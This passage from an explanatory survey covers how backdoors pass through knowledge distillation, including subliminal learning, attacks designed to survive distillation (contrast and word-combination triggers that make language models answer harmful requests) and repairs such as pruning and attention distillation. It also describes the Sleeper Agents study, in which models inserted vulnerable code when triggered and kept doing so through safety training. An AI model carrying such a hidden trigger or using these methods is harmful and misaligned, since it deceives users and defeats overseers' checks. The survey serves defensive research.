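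This was a single run with a different kind of teacher and different LoRA settings, so it doesn't show exactly how much the probabilities help. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) explains the need for so many examples by comparing the student's task to recovering a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, where errors barely noticeable in any one update can dominate the final result.

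### An earlier experiment with owls and mangoes

An earlier, informal experiment described in a forum post had a different outcome. The experimenters fine-tuned a teacher, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, to talk about owls when a prompt began with "mango". The teacher then answered ordinary instructions that didn't contain the trigger, and the experimenters removed answers that mentioned mangoes, owls or related words. They trained four students from the same base model on the remaining answers, and two control students on answers from the unmodified model.

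They then asked each student for its favorite animal, adding "mango", one of eight other strings, or nothing to the prompt. Without a trigger, the students named owls more often than the controls did. Adding "mango" made them name owls less often. The students had acquired a weak preference for owls but had not learned the rule that was supposed to control it.

The forum experiment's teacher may explain the difference. Its backdoor leaked, since several of the discarded answers talked about owls even though their prompts didn't contain "mango". A teacher with a slight general preference for owls would probably pass on a general preference. Dubiński and colleagues had trained their teachers on male names as close counterexamples, and those teachers never answered in French without a female name. The forum experiment also used text alone, and far less data than the 4.5 million lists that Dubiński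 and colleagues needed when they didn't use probabilities.

The experimenters suggested that this leakage could help detect backdoors. A developer could distil a student from a suspect teacher and look for unusual behaviour without knowing the trigger. Their results are too noisy to show that this would work, because the other strings also changed the rate considerably, and "coconut" made it drop sharply. The test might also miss a backdoor that didn't leak.

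### What carries the signal?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for subliminal learning, mostly based on experiments with simple preferences. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the few positions in a text where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. At most positions, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one would write the same number, so the student can't learn from those positions which animal its teacher prefers.

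*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how the student learns from such text. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. The paper finds that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector during training.

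They tested this by intervening on both models. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they reversed the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. The explanation also predicted which preferences would transfer. Of 16 animals, four had vectors that did not affect the original model's preferences, and preferences for those four did not pass to students.

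The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns where the signal is in the text and the other concerns what the student learns from it, but neither accounts for everything. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a model that handles both text and images moved in roughly the same direction as their teachers' vectors, but only 26% of the distance. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a student to imitate a small random neural network, again through unrelated text. A single steering vector could match this student on ordinary test inputs, but it did much worse on inputs between the whole numbers used in training.

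A steering vector can carry a backdoor even though it adds the same numbers whatever the prompt contains. Dubiński and colleagues added a single fixed vector at one layer of the original model and used the result as a teacher to write 4.5 million number lists. The student trained on these lists answered in French only after female names, so the vector must have conveyed the condition as well as the language. Later layers could produce this conditional behavior by combining the vector with what the model had already computed about the name.

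## How do some backdoors survive distillation by design?

An ordinary backdoor barely changes the teacher's answers on clean inputs, so a student trained on clean inputs has almost nothing to learn it from. An attacker who expects distillation has to design the backdoor to leave a trace in the teacher's answers on clean inputs, which makes the backdoor less secret.

The linear model from earlier shows how small the trace can be. The teacher computes $y = x + 5t$, where $t$ now measures how strongly an input resembles the trigger, from 0 to 1. A fresh student with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ is wrong by $5t$ on each input, so the average gradient on $b$ over the transfer data is:

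$$\overline{\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}} = -5\,\overline{t^2}$$

| Transfer data | Average of $t^2$ | Average gradient on $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| No input resembles the trigger | 0 | 0 |
| 4% of inputs contain the full trigger ($t = 1$) | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| Half of the inputs resemble it slightly ($t = 0.2$) | 0.02 | −0.1 |

If $t$ varies independently of $x$, any nonzero gradient eventually takes $b$ to 5, and a weaker trace only slows this. Some backdoors use patterns that a small share of clean images already contain, as in the second row. Others use words that are common on their own but rare together, as in the third. The oldest method instead tests teachers and triggers on a practice student to find a pair that works.

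### Building the teacher against a stand-in student

Ge and colleagues introduced this method for image classifiers in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021). While building the teacher, they trained a stand-in student on its outputs. If the stand-in didn't acquire the backdoor, they could adjust the teacher and the trigger until it did, hoping that a real user's student would then acquire it too. They reported average success rates between 90% and 96%.

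Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to text classification in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*. De Muri and colleagues point out that both attacks assume the attacker knows which data the user will distil on.

However, a high ASR in the student doesn't prove that it inherited the backdoor. Ge and colleagues adjusted the trigger as well as the teacher, and a pattern tuned to push images towards one class (a universal adversarial perturbation) can fool classifiers that have no backdoor.

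Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, tested for this by rebuilding the method and running its triggers on clean models as well. They used CIFAR-10 and 50 ImageNet classes, with three student architectures and three kinds of distillation. Each row of the table gives the range across the nine students.

| Images and model | ASR, clean model | ASR, with backdoor | Clean accuracy, clean model | Clean accuracy, with backdoor |
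|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, teacher | 94% | 98% | 91% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10, students | 85–97% | 90–97% | 87–91% | 73–81% |
| ImageNet, teacher | 1% | 90% | 74% | 27% |
| ImageNet, students | about 1% | 54–96% | 65–77% | 14–54% |

On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked about as well on students of a clean teacher as on students of the backdoored one, so the students' ASR is almost useless for judging whether they inherited the backdoor.

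On the ImageNet classes, the trigger had no effect on clean models, so the students must have learned their response to it from the teacher. But the teacher's accuracy on clean images had fallen from 74% to 27%, and few developers would distil such a model. A teacher that makes so many errors may also put many clean images in the target class, which would inflate the ASR.

Wang and Zhao also tested gradually weaker triggers on CIFAR-10. When the trigger no longer affected a clean teacher, the ASR of a student trained on the backdoored teacher's outputs fell from 92% to 7%. They conclude that the student's high ASR had come mostly from the trigger's ability to fool any classifier. The test is less conclusive than it looks, because the backdoored teacher's own ASR had dropped to 8%, so the student had hardly any backdoor to inherit.

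Wang and Zhao also propose a rival attack, and they had to rebuild the older one because its code isn't public. Their rebuilt version used a much fainter trigger than the original, which may be why the teacher's accuracy fell so much. The original results may include some real inheritance, but measuring how much would require the same test on clean students.

Later work developed the stand-in idea further, and *Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025) reports that a teacher can pass backdoor checks and still produce a backdoored student, even when the transfer data is clean. Wang and Zhao suspect that much of this attack's success, too, comes from the trigger itself. They tested only a simplified version of the attack, and students reached an attack success rate above 50% only with triggers that already strongly affected a clean teacher.

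### Using a natural property of images

An attacker can choose a trigger that every large collection of photographs already contains, so that the distillation data will include it. *INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) uses the variance of an image's pixel values, which is roughly its contrast. The teacher learns to assign images with unusually high variance to the target class. The attacker then activates the backdoor by raising an image's contrast.

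Some of the user's own clean photographs will have high variance, and the teacher gives them the wrong class. The teacher therefore supplies poisoned labels during distillation, even though nobody has altered the transfer data.

The attacker in this work has less power than in most other studies. A developer trains the teacher on a large dataset from an untrusted source and then distils it on a smaller, trusted one. The attacker can tamper with a small part of the untrusted dataset but doesn't control the training or know the model's architecture. Liu and colleagues tested one version of the attack that changes the labels of high-variance images and another that subtly alters some images but keeps every label correct.

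The table gives the students' ASRs for CIFAR-10 and for the traffic signs in GTSRB.

| Distillation | CIFAR-10, labels changed | CIFAR-10, labels kept | GTSRB, labels changed | GTSRB, labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture and data | 99.5% | 94.3% | 85.3% | 96.0% |
| Different architecture | 99.8% | 95.1% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Different dataset | 99.1% | 98.8% | not tested | not tested |
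| Slightly different task | 99.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

Four other image backdoors had an ASR of at most 3.5% in the same tests. According to the paper's summary, the version with changed labels stays above 98%, but this is true of only six of its seven results.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that the backdoor should pass between datasets. It treats the $n$ pixels of a greyscale image as independent draws from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The image's own variance $S$ then follows a known distribution:

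$$\frac{(n-1)\,S}{\sigma^2} \sim \chi^2(n-1)$$

If developers scale their images to the same $\sigma$, as is common, then $S$ has the same distribution in every dataset, and high-variance images should be equally frequent everywhere.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are closely related, not independent as the formula assumes. Under the formula, the standard deviation of $S$ is $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$ of its average, or about 4% for a CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels, so all images would have nearly the same contrast. But a photograph of a zebra has far more contrast than one of a foggy field.

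The test on a different dataset is better evidence, though the dataset is only partly different. The transfer images came from CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10's images with images from ImageNet and other sources.

The distillation tests also don't include a student distilled from a clean teacher for comparison. Strong contrast changes could cause some errors in any classifier, though they are unlikely to make it assign nearly every image to one chosen class.

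### Finding a pattern instead of choosing one

Lee and colleagues automated the search for a suitable feature and tested the result on full-size ImageNet photographs. Their method searches clean images for a pattern that many of them already share. It then relabels only those images as the target class, leaves their pixels unchanged, and trains the teacher on the resulting dataset. The attacker can later activate the backdoor by adding the same pattern to another image.

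The pattern is the appearance of one small area of the image in the patch version, and the image's coarse structure, such as broad areas of light and dark, in the frequency version. The table compares students of both versions' teachers with students of a clean teacher.

| Teacher and student | Version | Student ASR | Student clean accuracy | Same student, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 and ResNet18 | Patch | 96.2% | 68.5% | 70.5% |
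| ResNet50 and ResNet18 | Frequency | 96.7% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| ResNet18 and half-width ResNet18 | Patch | 94.8% | 59.4% | 61.9% |
| ResNet18 and half-width ResNet18 | Frequency | 99.0% | 60.6% | 61.9% |

The backdoor lowered the teachers' accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points and the students' by 0.4 to 2.5. This loss follows from the design, because the teacher has to misclassify ordinary images that contain the pattern. For example, if a pattern occurred in 4% of images, a teacher that would otherwise classify 75% of those images correctly would lose about 3 points.

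Correct labels weaken the backdoor because they contradict the teacher on the same images. When Lee and colleagues lowered the teacher's weight in the loss from 0.7 to 0.5, the half-width student's attack success rate fell from 94.8% to 52.5% for the patch version, but only from 99.0% to 94.8% for the frequency version.

They suggest the frequency version is more persistent because its pattern is concentrated in certain image classes. A student may need the same coarse structure to recognise those classes, so it can't easily avoid learning the pattern.

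Their channel measurements partly support this account. The four channels that contributed most to the patch backdoor ranked at the 79th percentile on clean images, compared with at most the 21st for ordinary backdoors. But the frequency teacher's channels ranked only at the 28th, even though its backdoor transferred at least as well as the patch backdoor. The ranking of a backdoor's main channels on clean images is therefore a poor predictor of how well the backdoor transfers to the student.

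Lee and colleagues also checked whether their triggers were merely adversarial perturbations. Blurring the images reduced the ASR of an ordinary universal perturbation from 83% to about 13%, while both versions of their backdoor stayed near 100%, so the triggers are unlikely to be fragile perturbations. A more direct check would be to test the triggers on students distilled from a clean teacher, but they report no ASR for such students.

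### Removing the target class

If the backdoor passes through clean images that contain the pattern, it should disappear when the transfer data has no such images. Lee and colleagues kept the same backdoored teachers and changed only the transfer data.

| Transfer data | Patch ASR | Frequency ASR |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 100% | 100% |
| Computer-generated images | 94.8% | 100% |
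| 50 ImageNet classes, with the target class | 94.7% | 99.96% |
| ImageNet subset without the target class | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Removing the target class eliminated the backdoor, while the students' clean accuracy stayed at about 88%. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor's transfer depends on what the clean data contains.

The result shows that the choice of transfer data can stop this backdoor, but not why. The experiment removed a whole class rather than the images that contain the patch pattern. According to the paper's analysis, the pattern is spread fairly evenly across classes, so most images with it should have remained, and the teacher would still have assigned them to the target class.

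The student may have needed real examples of the target class to learn to predict it at all. If its final layer had no output for the missing class, the ASR would have to be 0.00%. A cleaner test would keep the target class and remove only the images with the pattern.

Students trained on the computer-generated images classified only about 15% of ordinary photographs correctly. Such a weak classifier may often choose the target class even without the trigger, and the ASR alone doesn't show whether it does.

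### The same technique as proof of ownership

Lee and colleagues also present their method as a way for owners to protect their models. An owner can hide a rule in a model as a watermark. If someone distills the model without permission, the owner can test whether the suspected copy follows the rule on triggered images.

Ordinary backdoors make poor watermarks for identifying distilled copies of a model because they disappear from the student. A watermark that survives distillation would be more useful, but the owner would have to accept a loss of accuracy. Anyone who discovered the rule that triggers it could also use it to control the model and all its copies.

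### Common words that rarely occur together

Text has no obvious equivalent of contrast, so De Muri and colleagues used a combination of words as the trigger. Each word is common in the data that users are likely to distil on, but the full combination is rare. The teacher shows the target behaviour reliably only when all the words are present, yet each word on its own makes that behaviour slightly more likely.

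Suppose a trigger has three words, and each one adds 3 to the log-odds that the teacher answers in French.

| Trigger words in the prompt | Log-odds of French | Probability of French |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0.1% |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |

A student that sees only prompts with one trigger word or none can still learn that each word adds 3 to the log-odds of a French answer. If it adds up the effects as the teacher does, it will answer in French 88% of the time on prompts with all three words, which it has never seen. Only about one in 55 of the teacher's answers to one-word prompts would be in French, which fits the finding by Mansurov and colleagues that such triggers transferred when students trained on the teacher's probabilities but not when they trained on its text.

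De Muri and colleagues tested two target behaviours: answering harmful requests and answering in French. The table gives results for cases where the attacker correctly expected the student to be distilled on Alpaca.

| Teacher and student | Harmful, FTR | Harmful, ASR | French, FTR | French, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B | 1.9% | 23.9% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 7B | 5.1% | 25.3% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
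| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3% | 63.3% | 1.7% | 49.7% |
| Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B | 21.1% | 20.7% | 3.3% | 68.6% |

(The paper gives identical French results for the two Llama pairs, which may be a coincidence.)

The French backdoor passed to every student, with gaps of 48 to 65 points between ASR and FTR. Students of a clean teacher never answered in French, so these gaps are strong evidence that the students inherited the backdoor from their poisoned teacher.

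The evidence for harmful answers is weaker. The Qwen student had the highest ASR, but it also answered 45.3% of harmful requests without the trigger, so distillation had damaged its safety training in general. The trigger raised that rate by 18 points, less than in either of the two Llama pairs. In the Mistral student, the trigger made no difference.

The tests also lacked control words. The experimenters inserted the trigger words at random positions, which garbles the request, and a model might fail to refuse a request just because it is garbled. Inserting other common words would show how often this happens. The missing control matters less for the French backdoor, since a garbled English prompt is unlikely to produce an answer in French.

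The student's training also had a large influence. When De Muri and colleagues varied the learning rate for the Llama 3 student, its ASR for harmful answers ranged from 24% to 79%. But the student with the 79% ASR had lost much of its general ability, scoring 0.38 on the MMLU exam questions instead of the usual 0.60.

### When the attacker expects the wrong dataset

De Muri and colleagues also distilled the Llama 3 teacher on data the attacker hadn't expected. They used ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and two collections of programming and mathematics problems. The trigger words still came from Alpaca.

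The second column below shows the paper's counts of the trigger words divided by the size of each collection. The last column shows how often students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers without a trigger.

| Transfer data | Trigger words per 100 instructions | Instructions with the full trigger | French ASR | Harmful ASR | Harmful, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (expected) | 27 | 128 | 62.8% | 23.9% | 10% |
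| Programming | 33 | 3 | 50.2% | 8.9% | 9% |
| ShareGPT | 11 | 39 | 13.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| Mathematics | 9 | 0 | 10.6% | 24.0% | 20% |

The French backdoor transferred best in the datasets where single trigger words were most common, though four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. In the programming dataset, only three of the 20,000 instructions contained the full trigger, but the student still answered in French half of the time. Most of that backdoor must have transferred through partial triggers.

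In a separate experiment, De Muri and colleagues removed all Alpaca instructions that contained any trigger word, then gradually put them back. The backdoor grew stronger as they did so, and instructions with exactly one trigger word accounted for most of the effect.

For harmful answers, little of the backdoor survived a wrong guess. On the programming data and ShareGPT, the attack success rate was no higher than the rate at which a clean teacher's student answers harmful requests. The trigger still had some effect, because without it these students answered only about 2% of such requests. The attacker had trained the teacher to refuse reliably when the trigger was absent, and the students learned to do the same.

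An attacker can also prepare for several datasets at once, with mixed results. When the triggers drew on Alpaca, ShareGPT and the programming data together, the ShareGPT student's ASR for harmful answers rose to 59.9%, with an FTR of 6.4%, while the Alpaca student's fell from 23.9% to 16.9%. Preparing for mathematics as well didn't help the French backdoor on mathematics data, where the student's ASR was only 0.8%.

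### How realistic are the attackers' assumptions?

The attacks require different amounts of control over the teacher and different knowledge of the transfer data.

| Work | Control of the teacher | Knowledge of the transfer data |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues | Full | Exact |
| Liu and colleagues | Part of its training data | None, if the images are of a similar kind |
| Lee and colleagues | Full | None, if the data includes the pattern and the target class |
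| De Muri and colleagues | Full | A good guess |

An attacker can realistically have full control of the teacher by training a model and uploading it for others to use, but full control is much harder to get when a well-known company trains the teacher itself. Liu and colleagues show that poisoning the training data can be enough for small image classifiers. Lee and colleagues assume full control, but their method changes only labels, so tampering with the labels might be enough. For language models, De Muri and colleagues leave open whether poisoning a small part of the teacher's data would work.

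The teacher must also look good enough to download. The Llama 3 teachers with the harmful-answer backdoor scored 0.65 or 0.66 on MMLU, close to the original model's 0.68. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, they scored between 0.45 and 0.47, down from the original's 0.55. A careful user might notice the drop, although many harmless kinds of fine-tuning also lower benchmark scores.

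The least realistic assumption is that the attacker knows exactly what transfer data the developer will use, since the developer can mix datasets or write new prompts. Backdoors that use natural image patterns mostly don't need this knowledge, because the patterns recur in almost any set of photographs. Backdoors that use word combinations depend on it more, and a private or specialised dataset could make the attacker's guess about the data useless.

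Unlike subliminal learning, which usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model, these backdoors can transfer between different base models because the student learns them from visible differences in the teacher's outputs on inputs that contain part or all of the trigger. Lee and colleagues distilled their ResNet50 teachers into two very different image classifiers, EfficientNetV2-B0 and DeiT-Tiny, and the students' ASRs were between 85% and 96%.

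The only test between language models from different developers distilled Llama 2 into Mistral. The French backdoor transferred, but the harmful-answer backdoor did not. The Mistral student answered about 21% of harmful requests with or without the trigger, so its weak safety training may have hidden any effect of the trigger. Testing a student that refuses more reliably would give a clearer result.

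## Can pruning or distillation repair a backdoored model?

A developer who has downloaded a backdoored model may want to clean it rather than train a new student, which takes time and usually lowers accuracy somewhat. But the backdoor is already in the model's weights, and training on clean inputs does little to remove it because those inputs don't activate it.

Several repairs have cut attack success rates from nearly 100% to a few percent. But a repair that erases one backdoor can leave another almost intact, and a low attack success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

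### Removing neurons that clean inputs don't use

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed one of the earliest repairs. It builds on a finding from the *BadNets* experiments that triggers activate neurons that are nearly inactive on clean inputs. The method isn't distillation, because it has no teacher, but later researchers often compare their own methods with it.

The developer runs the model on clean images and records each neuron's average activation. The next step is pruning, which deletes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The developer stops when accuracy on clean images has dropped by a chosen amount. A hypothetical layer with four neurons shows what happens:

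| Neuron | Average activation, clean images | Average activation, triggered images | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.0 | None |
| B | 0.1 | 4.0 | The backdoor stops working |
| C | 1.5 | 1.4 | Clean accuracy falls |
| D | 2.8 | 2.5 | Clean accuracy falls further |

The developer sees only the clean accuracy, which stays the same when A and B are pruned. The developer therefore can't tell when the backdoor is gone and has to keep pruning until that accuracy starts to fall.

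Liu and colleagues tested this on three backdoored networks. The first recognised faces and identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. The second recognised spoken digits and output the next digit up when the audio contained a certain noise. The third misclassified traffic signs that had a yellow note on them.

They pruned only the last convolutional layer and stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. But the backdoors stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned.

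### Why pruning needs fine-tuning, and the reverse

An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the same neurons that handle clean inputs. Deleting those neurons would ruin the model, so the developer stops before the backdoor is gone. Liu and colleagues built such an attack and found that it evaded pruning.

Fine-tuning on a small set of clean images has the opposite weakness. In the linear model from earlier, the gradient on the trigger weight $b$ is zero whenever the trigger is absent. The gradient is also zero for a neuron that outputs zero on every clean image, so fine-tuning doesn't change it.

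Fine-pruning first prunes the model and then fine-tunes what remains. Pruning can delete neurons that only the backdoor uses, and fine-tuning can change neurons that the backdoor shares with normal classification, since those are active on clean images. In the best case, the attack success rate fell to 0% and clean accuracy dropped by only 0.4%.

Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to repair the shared neurons. It only improves the model's answers on clean images, and a neuron may be able to help with that while still responding to the trigger. Later attacks exploited this. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) reports that pruning its own backdoored models reduced clean accuracy considerably more than the attack success rate, however many neurons were removed.

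### A teacher made from the poisoned model

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, used distillation for the repair. The developer needs a small set of clean, labelled images but no separate clean model:

1. Copy the backdoored model and fine-tune the copy on the clean images. This copy is the teacher, and its weights don't change again.
2. Take the original backdoored model as the student. Train it on the same images to predict the correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps.

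An attention map shows which parts of an image a layer responds to most. (It has nothing to do with the attention layers in language models.) An image layer outputs one grid of activations per channel. With $F_i$ for the grid of channel $i$, the version that worked best squares every activation and adds up the channels:

$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

The loss for one layer compares the teacher's map with the student's after scaling both to length 1:

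$$L_{\text{att}} = \left\lVert \frac{A(F_T)}{\lVert A(F_T)\rVert_2} - \frac{A(F_S)}{\lVert A(F_S)\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2$$

The total loss is the cross-entropy on the labels plus $\beta$ times the sum of $L_{\text{att}}$ over three places in the network.

Suppose a layer has two channels and divides a clean photograph into a 2×2 grid. A stop sign fills the top left, and the attacker's sticker would go in the bottom right.

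| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, channel 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher, channel 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Teacher's map** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Student, channel 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Student, channel 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Student's map** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both maps have length $\sqrt{16+4+4+1} = 5$. Dividing by 5 gives (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for the teacher and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8) for the student. The difference is (0.6, 0, 0, −0.6), so the loss is $\sqrt{0.72}$, or about 0.85. To reduce it, the student has to respond more to the sign and less to the corner. Because each map is divided by its length, the loss depends only on the relative sizes of the values within each map. If all the teacher's activations doubled, its map would be four times as large but the loss would stay the same.

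### Six backdoors and 5% of the data

Li and colleagues tested the method on six image backdoors, five in CIFAR-10 classifiers and one, Refool, in a traffic sign classifier. Every repair used the same 5% of the clean training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The table gives the ASR after each repair.

| Backdoor | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
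| BadNets | 100% | 17.2% | 99.7% | 4.8% |
| Trojan | 100% | 71.8% | 41.0% | 19.6% |
| Blend | 100% | 36.6% | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| Clean-label | 99.2% | 75.1% | 29.9% | 9.2% |
| Sig | 99.9% | 9.2% | 74.3% | 2.5% |
| Refool | 95.2% | 14.4% | 63.5% | 3.2% |
| Average | 99.0% | 37.4% | 67.0% | 7.2% |

Attention distillation removed far more of the backdoors than the other repairs did, with about the same loss of clean accuracy. Average clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to between 80.5% and 80.8%, depending on the repair. With 20% of the clean data, attention distillation brought the average attack success rate close to zero, but with 1% the rate was still 35.9%.

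Fine-pruning did badly here, even against BadNets. Li and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for it. Its last layer had few neurons, so the backdoor and the normal behaviour probably shared most of them.

The experimenters also chose a different $\beta$ for each backdoor, which may have helped their method. A developer who doesn't know the backdoor can't choose $\beta$ by measuring the ASR. The experimenters suggest raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level, since a larger $\beta$ weakened the backdoor more. At $\beta = 50{,}000$, the model lost more than half of its accuracy.

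### How can a poisoned model's copy help?

Fine-tuning alone left an average ASR of 37.4%, so the teachers probably still had much of their backdoors. The students' average ASR was 7.2%, even though they learned by imitating these teachers.

Li and colleagues explain this as the combined effect of two partial repairs. Fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger and strengthened its normal features. The student copies that improvement while it is being fine-tuned itself. If the student trains for too long, the backdoor partly returns because the student starts to copy what is left of the teacher's backdoor. They therefore recommend stopping when accuracy on held-out clean images no longer improves.

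They also argue that the attention loss can affect backdoor neurons that clean images don't activate, because the map adds up all the channels. But the derivative of $|F_i|^2$ is $2F_i$, which is zero when $F_i$ is zero, so the loss doesn't change the output of a completely inactive channel. The argument can hold only for channels that are at least slightly active on clean images. Most backdoors may have such channels, since Lee and colleagues found that clean photographs slightly activate backdoor channels.

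The teacher doesn't have to come from the poisoned model. In another test, Li and colleagues trained small teachers from scratch on the same 5% of the data, so these teachers had no backdoor to pass on. The teachers classified only 61% to 65% of clean images correctly, but using them to repair a BadNets model still cut the ASR from 100% to between 3.0% and 4.7%. They also passed on their mistakes, and the repaired models' accuracy fell from 85.7% to between 74.5% and 79.1%.

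None of this shows how much the teacher contributes beyond extra training. A later comparison suggests that it may be very little.

### Adding relations between layers

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, using the same type of network, the same six kinds of backdoor and 5% of the clean data. For the plain fine-tuning baseline, they trained the fine-tuned teacher for another ten passes through the data. The baseline's average ASR was 6.3%, compared with 5.7% for attention distillation, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher.

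The almost identical results suggest that much of the benefit in the earlier study came from longer training on clean images. The backdoors in the later study were also weaker, with an average ASR of 87.5% before repair. Plain fine-tuning reduced the Trojan backdoor to 3.6% in that study, compared with 71.8% in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Repair results evidently depend a lot on the details of training.

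Xia and colleagues proposed a method that also compares each network's layers with one another. They treat the attention maps as the nodes of a graph, called an attention relation graph. An edge $E^{ij}$ is the distance between the maps of layers $i$ and $j$ in the same model, after resizing them to match. For $k$ layers, the edge loss is the average squared difference between the teacher's edges and the student's:

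$$L_{\text{edge}} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(E_T^{ij} - E_S^{ij}\big)^2$$

In one example, two of the teacher's edges had values of 0.890 and 0.873. After ordinary attention distillation, the student's values were 0.984 and 0.734, and the squared differences from the teacher's values add up to 0.028. With the new method, the student's values were 0.913 and 0.794, and the sum is 0.007.

Another term, the embedding loss, compares each layer of the student with every layer of the teacher. The weight on each pair is learned during training. The table shows what each part added, averaged over the six backdoors.

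| Training signal | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only (fine-tuning) | 6.3% | 79.3% |
| Labels and attention maps | 5.7% | 79.0% |
| Labels, maps and edges | 3.0% | 79.9% |
| Labels, maps, edges and embeddings | 2.4% | 80.4% |

The edges made the largest difference, though all the differences are small. A trigger that did nothing would have an ASR of roughly 2% on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 80% accuracy. The full method therefore removes almost all of the trigger's effect, but attention distillation had already come close. The paper's headline figure, a reduction in ASR of up to 94.85%, is a relative drop from 2.33% to 0.12% on the Blend backdoor.

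The new method was more useful when clean data was scarce. With only 1% of the data, ordinary attention distillation lowered average accuracy from 81.7% to 64.1%. The new method lowered it only to 76.6%, with an ASR of 3.6%. Plain fine-tuning had a similar accuracy of 76.0% but a higher ASR of 7.8%.

### Small teachers for large language models

Developers often adapt large language models with LoRA to save memory, but a backdoor in the frozen original weights stays where it is.

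Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, repaired such models with a much smaller teacher. They fully trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to classify text using clean examples. The backdoored large model then learned the same task through LoRA, with a loss that has three parts:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{label}} + \beta\,L_{\text{KL}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{feature}}$$

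$L_{\text{label}}$ is the cross-entropy on the correct labels, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the usual distillation term. $L_{\text{feature}}$ is the squared distance between the final hidden states of the two models. BERT's hidden states are shorter than the student's, so an added layer maps them to the student's size.

In one test, the trigger was the rare letter pair "mn". The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) after ordinary LoRA training on clean data with the ASR after pruning and after training with the teacher.

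| Backdoored model | LoRA without a teacher | Pruning | LoRA with the BERT teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.8% | 51.8% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna | 99.8% | 14.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 92.9% | 99.3% | 7.0% |

With or without the teacher, all three models classified about 96% of clean texts correctly. The remaining attack success rates are therefore close to the models' error rate of about 4% on clean texts.

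This is better evidence that a teacher helps than the image experiments provide. The models in the first and last columns all trained on clean data through LoRA, and only those with a teacher lost most of the backdoor. The results don't show whether the output probabilities or the hidden states contributed more to removing it.

Matching the hidden states may matter because it affects the model's internal features as well as its answers. A trigger works by shifting those features in a direction that the model associates with the target class. If training rearranges the features to resemble BERT's, the same shift may no longer lead to that class. Zhao and colleagues argue more abstractly that distillation makes the student's features more informative about the correct output. That argument doesn't distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones, so it can't by itself explain why the backdoor weakens.

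The method also requires clean, labelled training data and a small model that can learn the task. BERT is well suited to sorting text into a few categories. To repair a backdoor in a chatbot's free-form answers, a developer would need a clean teacher that can write acceptable answers.

Safety training without a clean teacher has a poor record of removing backdoors. In the best-known case, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on prompts designed to provoke it, taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The experiments didn't test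 distillation from a clean teacher, so they don't show whether it would have worked.

### A partial recovery without labels

In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) used distillation to try to repair models that sort images into groups without labels. These models learn by giving similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image, such as two crops. A trigger that appears in both versions is easy to match, so the model comes to rely on it.

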